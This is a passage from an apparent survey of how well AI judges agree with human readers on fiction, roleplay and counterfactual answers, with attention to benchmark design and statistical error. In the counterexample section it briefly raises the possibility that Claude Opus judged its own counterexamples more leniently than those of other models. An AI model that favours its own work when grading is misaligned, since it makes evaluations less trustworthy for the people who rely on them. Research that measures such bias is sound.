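Even a perfect judge of these readers' tastes would therefore score below 100%, but nobody knows by how much. Fein and colleagues didn't ask individual readers to choose between the same pairs, so LitBench has no human score to compare a judge's score with either.

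In a test with human readers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the Llama-based reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers then compared the two stories for each prompt. They chose the one the model had rated best 56.4% of the time.

This is a modest result for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, though Fein and colleagues see it as validation. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 61% if every vote were independent, but votes on the same pair aren't, so the true interval is wider. The workers may also have disagreed with one another, in which case even an ideal model could not have matched most of their votes. The paper doesn't separate the model's errors from disagreement between workers.

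The trained model did even worse on most of the other writing datasets the researchers tried. These mainly contain machine-written text, and some compare edited versions of a draft.

| Dataset | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 2,480 | 78% |
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

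All six datasets are about writing, but the model predicted preferences well on only one or two of them. If accuracy on Reddit stories doesn't carry over to edited drafts, a high score on mathematics is weak evidence of accuracy on either.

### The same judges on both benchmarks

Two judges, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, appear in both studies, so the gap between the benchmarks doesn't come only from the choice of judges.

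| Judge | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, all English | WritingPreferenceBench, English fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.0% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 49.3% | 40.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 agreed with Reddit voters on 71% of stories and with annotators on only 41%, although both sets consist of English fiction.

WritingPreferenceBench removed faulty texts, which may account for some of this. LitBench did not, so its judges could sometimes pick the preferred story by noticing a mistake in the other. But Fein and colleagues report that grammatical errors and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losing stories in their sample. Annotators also gave the two texts in WritingPreferenceBench pairs very different scores, which should have made the pairs easier for a judge that shared their standards.

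The judging criteria may matter more. Ying and colleagues' annotators gave their highest score for originality and marked down competent but predictable writing, while Reddit readers could vote for whatever they enjoyed. Marco and colleagues found that lay readers and experts value different features, which is a reason to expect the two groups to pick different winners. When they do, a judge can't agree with both.

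Authorship is another possible explanation. People wrote the LitBench stories, while language models wrote those in WritingPreferenceBench. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that models agreed with people better on human-written text. The LitBench reward model did much worse on machine-written stories even though ordinary readers still judged them, so a switch to expert readers can't be the whole explanation. Stories by the same one or two models may be more alike, which would weaken any preference between them.

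The instructions also differed, because only Fein and colleagues tuned theirs to the labels. To find out which difference matters most, a study would need one group of readers to judge human and machine stories under the same conditions, with the judges' instructions held fixed.

### Whether reasoning improves judgements of fiction

Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when they trained their generative model to write an analysis before naming the winner. They concluded that reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. But they trained the model on explanations written by GPT-4.1, which was only 70.2% accurate on LitBench, so it may have picked up GPT-4.1's weaknesses.

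Later work supports that alternative. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, an October study of how a judge's size affects its performance on stories, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) first trained a 32B model on 21,000 LitBench pairs. The model named the winner without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then trained smaller judges, from 0.6B to 14B, on its verdicts.

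At every size, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than those that only gave an answer. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the judges learned to reason. An untrained 4B judge scored 60.0%. Training it to copy a larger model's reasoning raised its score to 64.7%, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning, raised it to 83.2%.

These scores measure agreement with the 32B model, not with readers. If the 4B judge's errors were unrelated to the 32B model's, it would match the votes on only about 69% of pairs. The true figure could be higher, since the two models may make some of the same mistakes. The reasoning judges were also trained differently from the answer-only judges, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

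Larger models were only slightly better at predicting the votes themselves. The 32B model reached 79%, compared with 78% for Fein and colleagues' 8B model, although the two studies used different test pairs. Fein and colleagues also found no significant gain from size among generative models that simply named the winner. Noise in the votes might limit all these models to just under 80%, but neither study tested this.

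Raychev and colleagues also found that the more accurate reasoning judges were usually less effective for training a writer model, as measured by the 32B model's verdicts. They did not have people evaluate the resulting stories.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides a fourth comparison, using labels from professional screenwriters. The judge models chose between two continuations of a story, given its characters, earlier events and an outline of what should happen next. A 32B score-only model matched these labels on 54.1% of 500 test pairs. A generative model of the same size, trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, reached 63.1%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 68.3%.

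The four studies don't agree on whether reasoning helps.

| Study | Source of the labels | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit votes | 78% | 72% |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | Screenwriters | 54.1% | 63.1% after imitation, 68.3% after reinforcement learning |
| Ying and colleagues, English | Trained annotators | 46.8–62.6% | 56.8–81.8% |
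| Raychev and colleagues, 4B model | A 32B judge's verdicts | Lower than with reasoning | 64.7% after imitation, 83.2% after reinforcement learning |

In the two studies that tried both methods, reinforcement learning beat imitation. Score-only models had less consistent results, matching the best result on LitBench but barely beating guessing on the screenwriters' pairs. The amount of training data may matter as much as the type of model, since Fein and colleagues had about 44,000 pairs of human-written stories to train on for LitBench, while the screenwriters had labelled only about 4,000 pairs.

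A well-argued explanation is therefore not good evidence that a judge's verdict is correct. Fein and colleagues did find that, across all models, accuracy was 14.8 points higher when judges' explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations had little relation to accuracy.

### Professional writers and recent judges

The screenwriters' labels are the closest of these criteria to an editor's choice. Li, Lei and colleagues also tested two commercial models on the 500 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 62.0%, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between them is too small to show that either model is better.

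These pairs also let a judge check whether a continuation follows the outline and keeps the characters consistent, and the screenwriters used such criteria too. The same models might do worse on purely aesthetic choices.

The researchers kept a pair for training only if Gemini chose the same story in both orders and agreed with the screenwriter. About 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs, or roughly a third, met both conditions. A judge that guessed independently each time would meet them for a quarter of the pairs.

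It's hard to say how good a result 62% is because we don't know how often screenwriters agree with one another on these pairs. Earlier research doesn't settle how much agreement to expect. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile as evidence that expert readers agree closely when ranking prose and poetry, while Li, Lei and colleagues cite recent studies in which agreement between human evaluators was low.

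The judges named in these larger studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so their accuracy may understate what current models can do. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (September 2026) is the newest comparison with people, but it compared a judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers on only 30 pairs. Reviewers didn't know which model had written which text. They judged separately which text followed the instructions better and which was the better piece of creative writing, with ties allowed.

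| Question | Judge agrees with reviewer | Weighted kappa | Judge's verdict unchanged after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which follows the instructions better? | 63.3% | 0.54 | 76.7% |
| Which is better creative writing? | 40.0% | 0.08 | 83.3% |

With so few pairs, the confidence intervals for the two agreement rates overlap (about 46–78% and 25–58%). Only one reviewer rated each pair, so part of the disagreement on quality may be ordinary variation between readers. But the judge was slightly more consistent about quality than about instructions, so random verdicts are unlikely to explain its low agreement with the reviewers on quality. It seems to have had a stable preference that the reviewers didn't share.

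## Evidence from roleplay and counterfactual questions

In studies of roleplay, automated judges' agreement with people ranges from chance to about 95%. Much of this variation is probably due to how different the compared answers were. There is much less evidence on counterfactual questions, such as how history would have gone without some event, and in the most closely related study people agreed only weakly with one another.

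### What a judge of roleplay has to notice

Researchers divide roleplay ability in different ways. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) tests emotional understanding, decision-making, moral alignment and consistency with the character. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven measures for characters alone. Its guide covers, for example, whether a character keeps to what it could know (an ordinary farmer shouldn't explain advanced magical theory), avoids sounding like a generic AI assistant, and gives replies that move the story forward.

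Some roleplay faults appear only over many turns. Suppose an innkeeper tells a guest that she never learned to read, and thirty turns later reads a letter aloud. The later reply may be lively and well written, and a judge that sees only that reply will miss the contradiction. Showing the judge the whole conversation lets it catch the contradiction. But if two models each write only the next reply to the same conversation, the comparison doesn't measure how well either would have kept up the character over thirty turns of its own.

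Engagement is also hard to judge from one reply. A model that ends every message on a cliffhanger might win each comparison but become tiresome by the tenth message.

### Roleplay in WritingPreferenceBench

WritingPreferenceBench, the set of writing pairs without obvious mistakes, includes a roleplay category. *Beyond Correctness* doesn't give the number of roleplay pairs, but the published percentages are consistent with 29 in English and 13 in Chinese. The table shows five of the 14 judges, including those with the highest and lowest English scores.

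| Judge | English pairs correct, of 29 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Chinese pairs correct, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 72.4% | 54–85% | 8 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 17 | 58.6% | 41–74% | 9 |
| o4-mini | 16 | 55.2% | 38–72% | 5 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 15 | 51.7% | 34–69% | 6 |
| o3, high effort | 12 | 41.4% | 26–59% | 5 |

The 14 judges average 49.8% in English and 46.7% in Chinese. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's English interval excludes 50%, and this is weak evidence because if 14 judges guessed independently, the best of them would get at least 21 of the 29 pairs right about one time in six. Pooling the judges adds little evidence, because they all saw the same pairs.

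These results are consistent with judges that can't assess roleplay at all, but also with judges that are right two-thirds of the time. They also cover only single pieces of writing, not conversations, so they leave out most of what makes roleplay difficult.

### Choosing the next reply

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test. Each item has a character profile, a conversation so far, and two candidate next replies. The material comes from four existing roleplay datasets, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote alternative replies where a dataset had none. Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in natural language processing, compared the replies on seven roleplay abilities and on general qualities such as coherence.

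The percentages imply about 431 pairs in total. RoleRM, in the last column, is a reward model that the researchers trained for this task.

| Ability | Pairs | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing and advancing the story | 54 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 68.5% | 90.7% |
| Moving between scenes | 66 | 68.2% | 65.9% | 62.9% | 90.9% |
| Staying in character | 71 | 66.9% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 80.3% |
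| Following instructions | 50 | 71.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Safety | 59 | 78.8% | 60.2% | 61.0% | 91.5% |
| Coherence over several turns | 63 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 62.7% | 82.5% |
| Attractiveness (engaging, expressive language) | 68 | 67.6% | 62.5% | 61.8% | 88.2% |
| Average | | 69.1% | 67.6% | 65.2% | 88.3% |

All three general-purpose models did clearly better than chance but were wrong on about a third of pairs. The differences between their averages are within the margin of error, which is about 4 points for each model.

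The benchmark gives mixed support to the idea that judges do best where they have something definite to check. GPT-5 was much better at recognising which reply followed instructions than which was more attractive, but it did worst on safety, which one might expect to be fairly checkable. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model, did better on attractiveness (78%) than on instructions (66%).

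The benchmark's rule for selecting pairs probably made judging easier than it is in real use. The benchmark included a pair only if the preferred reply was better on at least one quality and no worse on any other. Users often have to choose between a vivid reply that strays from the character and a dull one that stays in character, and the benchmark excludes all such pairs.

RoleRM's score of 88.3% shows that a small model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, can learn what these annotators wanted. Ding and colleagues kept the training and test data separate, but the people who ranked the training replies worked from the same list of abilities, so the score doesn't show whether RoleRM would match the preferences of people who roleplay for fun. CharacterRM, an earlier reward model for roleplay, scored only 61.1% on this benchmark, below several general reward models. Like LitBench's story model, it did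 not transfer well from one set of preferences to another of the same kind.

### Recognising who is speaking

Some questions about roleplay have correct answers. In a novel, for example, the author decides who says each line, so a judge's guess about the speaker is either right or wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a model that can't tell which character is speaking can't be trusted to assess how well someone plays that character.

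The test uses exchanges between two people from English novels, Chinese screenplays and a video series in which experts explain one subject to listeners ranging from children to fellow experts. The model is given the first speaker's identity and has to choose the second speaker from four profiles, or five for the videos. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong options are the character profiles most similar to the correct one.

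The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time. Most models scored between 40% and 60%, while human participants scored 90.8%.

The gap between people and models partly results from how the researchers selected the questions. They started with more than 110,000 exchanges and discarded every one in which an older model, Qwen-max, put more than 50% confidence on the right speaker, which left 28,565. Other language models are likely to find the same exchanges hard, but people may not, so the filter lowers the models' scores more than people's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may introduce bias.

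The headline result also makes the errors look broader than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always had the right character among their top two choices out of four. They had trouble choosing between those two, who might be sisters of similar age and temperament.

It's unclear how much this matters for judging, because a judge of roleplay is already told which character it is assessing and has to decide which of two replies suits that character better. Recognising a character's voice should help, but PersonaEval doesn't measure whether models that do this better also agree more with people about quality.

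Models that reason at length did better on PersonaEval, while fine-tuning on roleplay data did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it. The benefit of reasoning is clearer here than in the studies of fiction, perhaps because each question has a right answer that a model can work towards. A judge could therefore do well on PersonaEval for the same reasons it does well on other closed-form questions, and still be poor at judging the quality of dialogue.

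### Why EvolvingWorld found 95% agreement

EvolvingWorld tests roleplay over much longer stretches. A language model continues a classic novel from a given point for up to 20 scenes, with up to 50 turns in each. It plays the characters and keeps track of the world around them. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the result from 0 to 100 on each of 20 measures.

Zong and colleagues checked these scores against human judgments on 60 samples, 20 for each of three pairs of models. Three native English speakers compared the two models' stories in each sample, which took about an hour, and the majority decided. The researchers counted the story with the higher average score as the judge's choice, because the judge never compared the stories directly.

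The table shows the results for the characters and for the world. The score gap is the difference between the models' average scores on the whole benchmark.

| Models compared | Part | Score gap | People preferred the higher-scored model | Judge agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-Chat | Characters | 16 | 95% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-Chat | World | 11 | 90% | 85% |
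| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-4o | Characters | 14 | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-4o | World | 9 | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with and without EvolvingWorld training | Characters | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with and without EvolvingWorld training | World | 19 | 100% | 100% |

The judge's agreement with people averages 95.8%. So does the share of samples in which people preferred the higher-scored model. A rule that ignored the stories and always named the stronger model would therefore have matched people about as often as the judge did. (The human figure counts ties as wins, so it may be slightly too high, but ties were rare.)

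The untrained Qwen model averaged only 21 out of 100 for its characters, so almost any careful reader could have told its stories from the trained model's. People also agreed closely on the overall comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.8, as one would expect when one side is usually much better.

The same quality can look easy or hard to judge depending on which pairs are compared. On character consistency, EvolvingWorld's judge matched the human majority in all 60 samples. In RoleRMBench, GPT-5 picked the preferred reply in only 66% of the pairs on staying in character. Besides using different judges, the two tests used different material. EvolvingWorld's judge compared whole stories from models of unequal ability, in which small lapses add up, while GPT-5 compared two single replies to the same message.

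Differences in ability between the compared models probably also explain much of the gap between the EvolvingWorld and WritingPreferenceBench results. WritingPreferenceBench screened out answers with serious faults, while a weak model in EvolvingWorld could end its story early by producing invalid output. But these differences may not explain the whole gap, because WritingPreferenceBench's annotators did not find the paired answers close in quality, and EvolvingWorld used a newer judge.

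Zong and colleagues could have run a harder check by asking people to compare two models they had already tested, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose characters averaged 85.4 and 85.2. If people clearly preferred one and the judge picked the same one, the judge's scores would be much more trustworthy. The existing check shows that the judge can order models that are far apart. That is useful for finding out whether training has improved a weak model, but it is little evidence that the judge can choose between two good ones.

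### What can be checked in a "what if" answer

Counterfactual questions fall between closed-form questions and stories. They have no single right answer, but an answer can contradict the premise, misstate known facts or claim an implausible consequence.

The Vicuna set includes a question about what would have happened if the Suez Canal had never been constructed. The table lists three claims from a cautious hypothetical answer, A, and four from a more colourful one, B.

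| Answer | Claim | Can a judge check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ships between Britain and India would have kept going round Africa. | Yes. It follows from the premise and the map. |
| A | Sailing ships would have competed with steamers on Asian routes for longer. | Partly. Sailing ships made little use of the canal, but how much longer they would have lasted is a guess. |
| A | Britain would have had less reason to occupy Egypt in 1882. | No. Historians disagree about how much the canal mattered compared with Egypt's debts and the revolt there. |
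| B | The canal opened in 1896. | Yes, and it's wrong. The canal opened in 1869. |
| B | Europe's sea trade with Asia would have ended. | Yes, and it's implausible. European ships had been reaching Asia round Africa since 1498. |
| B | Egypt's president Nasser would have nationalised the canal later than 1956. | Yes, and it breaks the premise, since there would be no canal. |
| B | Cairo would have become a great railway hub between two seas. | No. A railway linked Alexandria and Suez through Cairo by 1858, but how far it would have grown is open. |

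A judge with good general knowledge should reject B, and validation on factual questions is some evidence that it will. If B's three mistakes were corrected, knowledge of dates would no longer help the judge choose between A's careful account of shipping and empire and B's more imaginative one about railways. Some readers would prefer A because it claims less, and others would prefer B because they hadn't thought of the railway.

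Even the premise needs interpretation. The canal might never have been built because nobody tried, or because the company ran out of money halfway. In the second case, Egypt might still have had large debts and Britain a reason to intervene. A judge and a reader who imagine different versions can disagree about A without either making a mistake.

Neither MT-Bench nor WritingPreferenceBench tests judges on such questions or on counterfactual story rewriting, in which a model receives a short story with one event changed and has to revise the ending only as much as necessary.

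A story rewritten in this way is easier to check than an imagined alternative history. If the heroine leaves her umbrella at home and walks through the rain, an ending in which she arrives dry needs an explanation. A judge can also compare the new ending with the old one for needless changes. But if two endings both fit the change, the judge again has to decide which is the better story.

### Counterexamples to definitions

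The closest evidence with human verdicts comes from philosophy. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models invent counterexamples to definitions of 20 everyday concepts. One definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. The counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing, since poker is still a game.

Judging a counterexample to a definition of "game" is like judging a "what if" answer, because only part of the judgment can be checked. A judge can use mostly logic to check whether the definition covers the imagined case, but whether the case really is a game depends on how people understand the word.

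The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students marked 60 counterexamples as valid or invalid. Claude Opus 4.5, which had written all 60, also judged them. Each verdict assessed one counterexample rather than comparing two.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (10 pairs of raters) | 0.10 to 0.38 | 0.27 |
| One person and Opus (5 pairs) | 0.23 to 0.46 | 0.33 |
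| Majority of the people and Opus | 0.42 | |

Opus agreed with individual people slightly more than they agreed with each other, so it passes the usual comparison with the human ceiling. But it accepted 60% of the counterexamples, while people accepted only 32% on average. Across 300 comparisons between Opus's verdicts and those of the five people, 108 were disagreements, and in 96 of these Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. The difference in acceptance rates alone guarantees at least 84 disagreements.

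One counterexample to a definition of games was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game. Opus accepted the counterexample and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists. People more often gave a short, intuitive verdict, such as "seems totally fine".

A judge that is too generous can still rank models correctly if it is equally generous to all of them. Drucker and Mahowald sensibly treat Opus's acceptance rates as upper bounds. They also report that, across whole series of attacks and repairs, Opus accepted 36% of counterexamples when it had written them itself, but only 21% when three other models took turns writing them. This may be because Opus writes better counterexamples, but it may also be partly because Opus judges its own more leniently. The human check included only counterexamples written by Opus, so it can't separate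 the two explanations.

### What weak human agreement does to validation

When people disagree, even a perfect judge gets a low score. Suppose two randomly chosen readers prefer the same answer with probability *a*, and that every pair of answers divides readers equally strongly. If a judge picks the more popular answer on a share *q* of pairs, the chance that it matches a randomly chosen reader is

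$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{2a - 1}$$

The square root shrinks the judge's lead over guessing. The table compares a judge that always picks the more popular answer with one that picks it 80% of the time.

| How often two readers agree | Score of a perfect judge | Score of an 80% judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 78% | 19 points |
| 80% | 89% | 73% | 15 points |
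| 60% | 72% | 63% | 9 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

If readers agree 60% of the time, a score of 63% could come from a fairly good judge. Lower agreement also makes it harder to tell good judges from mediocre ones. A test with 29 pairs has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it couldn't reliably separate the two judges in any row except perhaps the first. If readers split evenly on every pair, adding more pairs wouldn't help separate the judges.

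Weak agreement among people also makes it easier to claim that a judge is as good as a person, because the judge only has to agree with people as often as they agree with each other. Opus met this standard while accepting nearly twice as many counterexamples as people did. Anyone using this comparison should therefore also check whether the judge is more lenient or stricter than people.

Asking several people about each item helps when their disagreements are random. Drucker and Mahowald also had raters score how important each counterexample was, from 1 to 5. Opus's scores correlated at 0.44 on average with those of individual human raters, but at 0.59 with the human consensus. Some of the apparent disagreement with Opus was therefore variation between individual raters.

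More raters can't settle a disagreement about what the question means. Under one definition, to accuse is to say someone did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted it as valid, one thought it was an accusation that the definition already covered, and one thought the definition was ambiguous. A hundred more raters would measure that split more precisely, but a judge still couldn't agree with all of them.

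## Choosing the questions

A win rate is an average over questions, so it depends on which questions are included. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's ranking score as an average over a distribution of prompts. By that definition, two leaderboards with different mixes of prompts measure different things, so they can rank the same models differently and both be correct.

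### What the ranking is supposed to cover

The claim that model A beats model B at roleplay needs a different sample depending on whether it is about a fixed list of prompts, what real users ask, or kinds of roleplay that nobody has tested yet.

| Claim | Sample it needs | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A wins on these 80 prompts | The 80 prompts | Repeating the verdicts |
| A wins on what users of this service ask | A random sample of their requests | Other requests, repeated verdicts |
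| A wins on open-ended tasks in general | A random sample of task types, with several prompts of each | Other task types, other requests, repeated verdicts |

Even a claim limited to a fixed list of prompts has some error, because the judge's verdicts vary between runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, took 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, kept two models' answers fixed, and ran the same GPT-4.1 judge three times on one day. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts between any two runs. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled. In a category of ten prompts, the same rate would change about two outcomes per rerun, and both could easily favour the same model. A one-point difference in the overall score can also change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard.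 Ranked with 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

### How much error a few questions leave

For the claim about users, the main problem is that a different sample of requests would have given a different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imagined set. If the questions are independent and model A's true win rate is *p*, the standard error of its win rate on *n* questions is

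$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the win rate is near 50%, its standard error over *n* independent comparisons is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of *n*. The table includes the EQ-Bench creative-writing set, which has 32 prompts according to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025).

| Questions | Example | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Roleplay in the Vicuna set or MT-Bench | 15.8 points |
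| 32 | EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | 8.8 points |
| 80 | All of MT-Bench | 5.6 points |
| 250 | Creative writing in Arena-Hard v2 | 3.2 points |
| 500 | Hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2 | 2.2 points |

A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. Ties, counted as half a win, reduce the standard error a little. With 10 questions, it falls from 15.8 points to 14.1 if a fifth of the verdicts are ties.

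Category scores from the Vicuna set and MT-Bench are based on too few questions to be of much use for comparing similar models. Two equally good models would split ten roleplay questions 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Across MT-Bench's eight categories, they would have a 60% chance of splitting at least one 8–2 or more unevenly, which could be mistaken for a real strength. MT-Bench's follow-up turns double the number of answers but not the number of independent questions, since each follow-up continues the same conversation.

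Developers can reduce the error without more questions when they compare two models through their results against a shared opponent. Miller recommends subtracting the two models' scores question by question, which removes variation that comes from some questions being hard for both. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.)

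### Categories, questions and repeated verdicts

More questions of the same kinds don't help much with a claim about kinds that nobody has tested. Suppose a benchmark has *C* categories with *Q* questions in each, and the judge gives *R* verdicts on every question. The variance of model A's average win rate is then

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{CQ} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{CQR}$$

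where σ<sub>c</sub> measures how much A's advantage varies between categories, σ<sub>q</sub> how much it varies between questions within a category, and σ<sub>r</sub> how much repeated verdicts on one question vary. Only the number of categories reduces the category term.

If A's advantage varies between categories with a standard deviation of 10 points, using eight categories leaves a standard error of 10/√8, or about 3.5 points, no matter how many questions each category contains. The table shows the total standard error when each question gets one verdict, there are no ties, and A wins about half the time.

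| Categories | Questions in each | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 6.5 points |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 3.9 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 3.6 points |
| 32 | 10 | 320 | 3.3 points |

For this purpose, 320 questions spread over 32 categories are slightly better than 8,000 spread over eight.

These figures describe A's average over all task types. Its result on any one new type is much less certain, with an error of √(10² + 3.5²), or 10.6 points, even if the eight tested categories had unlimited questions. The same arithmetic applies to a judge's accuracy, so a developer who validates a judge on eight kinds of task may know its average accuracy quite well and still be badly wrong about its accuracy on roleplay.

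The formula assumes that the categories were picked at random from a larger set, that they count equally, and that questions and repeated verdicts are independent. More generally, *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that the larger error is right when the population contains groups that the sample missed. If the claim covers only MT-Bench's eight categories, the category term disappears. MT-Bench uses those categories because they were common among users, so they aren't a random sample of task types, and the error on other types could be larger than the formula gives.

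The formula also leaves out the judge's bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging reduces random variation but not the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in an MT-Bench score at the benchmark's default settings.

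Judge calls are usually better used on new questions than on repeated verdicts. In Yagubyan's tests, 44.7% of the variance in scores for single answers came from differences between repeats of the same question, and the rest came from differences between questions. If the variance in pairwise verdicts splits the same way, a second verdict on every question would cut the variance within categories by 22%, while using the same calls on new questions would cut it by half.

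### Ways to draw prompts

A simple random sample from a service's logs is the natural choice for a claim about its users because it reproduces their mix of requests, including the dull and repetitive ones. But it contains few examples of anything rare. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, describes a classifier that finds creative-writing prompts among Chatbot Arena's. Tested against a stronger setup's labels, it was 96.1% accurate. It found 96.6% of the creative prompts, and 66.7% of the prompts it selected were creative. These figures imply that about 7.5% of the test sample was creative writing. A random sample of 500 such prompts would contain about 38 creative ones, which leaves an error of 8 points for that category.

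Stratified sampling draws a set number of prompts from each category, so that rare categories have enough to score. To estimate the overall win rate, the developer multiplies each category's win rate by its share of real traffic and adds the results. Suppose 80% of requests are for writing, 15% for roleplay and 5% for counterfactuals. With 250 prompts from each category, the standard error of the overall win rate is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a simple random sample of 750. But the random sample would include only about 38 counterfactual prompts, while the stratified sample has enough to give a usable score for that category.

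Clustering prompts by topic makes the sample more varied. Software groups prompts with similar content, and the developer takes a few from each group so that a popular topic doesn't crowd out the others. But if the developer takes the same number from every group, rare topics count as much as common ones. The average score then doesn't reflect how often users ask about each topic, unless the developer weights the groups by size.

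Selecting hard prompts deliberately reduces diversity. If two models both answer "hi" well, the judge's choice between them is mostly noise, so discarding such prompts makes the remaining verdicts more informative. The definition of "hard" determines which tasks remain.

### How Arena-Hard selected its prompts

Arena-Hard is a widely used benchmark that combines topic clustering with a difficulty filter. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations. Software sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.

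The researchers dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, which left more than 500 topics. They chose 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each. (An earlier post by Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, gives a stricter cutoff of 6 for the topic average.)

The filter is strict. In LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), a different model applied the same seven criteria to over a million Arena prompts, and only about 20% scored 6 or more. An ordinary story prompt has almost no chance of passing. A request for a ghost story, for example, doesn't call for technical accuracy, so it would have to meet all six other criteria, including active problem-solving and real-world application. Li, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may favour technical subjects.

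The method worked well for ranking models overall. The researchers applied it to WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The ranking from the selected prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts. The original Arena-Hard produced non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, partly because it has 500 prompts and MT-Bench has 80.

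None of this shows that hard technical prompts can rank models as writers, especially models of similar overall strength.

### The creative-writing set in the later version

Arena-Hard v2 added a separate set for creative writing, but published descriptions of its size conflict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 hard prompts and 250 creative ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* describes 750 prompts split evenly between mathematics or coding and creative writing, which would mean 375 of each. Yorke worked directly with the hard set and counted 500 prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, so the first description is right. The 750 prompts split about evenly only if coding and mathematics count as separate groups.

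The judge isn't fixed either. Liu, Yu and colleagues list GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as the defaults. According to Yorke, the benchmark's documentation names Gemini 2.5 with a correction for style as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. The judge compares each model's answers with o3-mini's on hard prompts and with Gemini 2.0 Flash's on creative ones, so a score of 60% means something different in each set.

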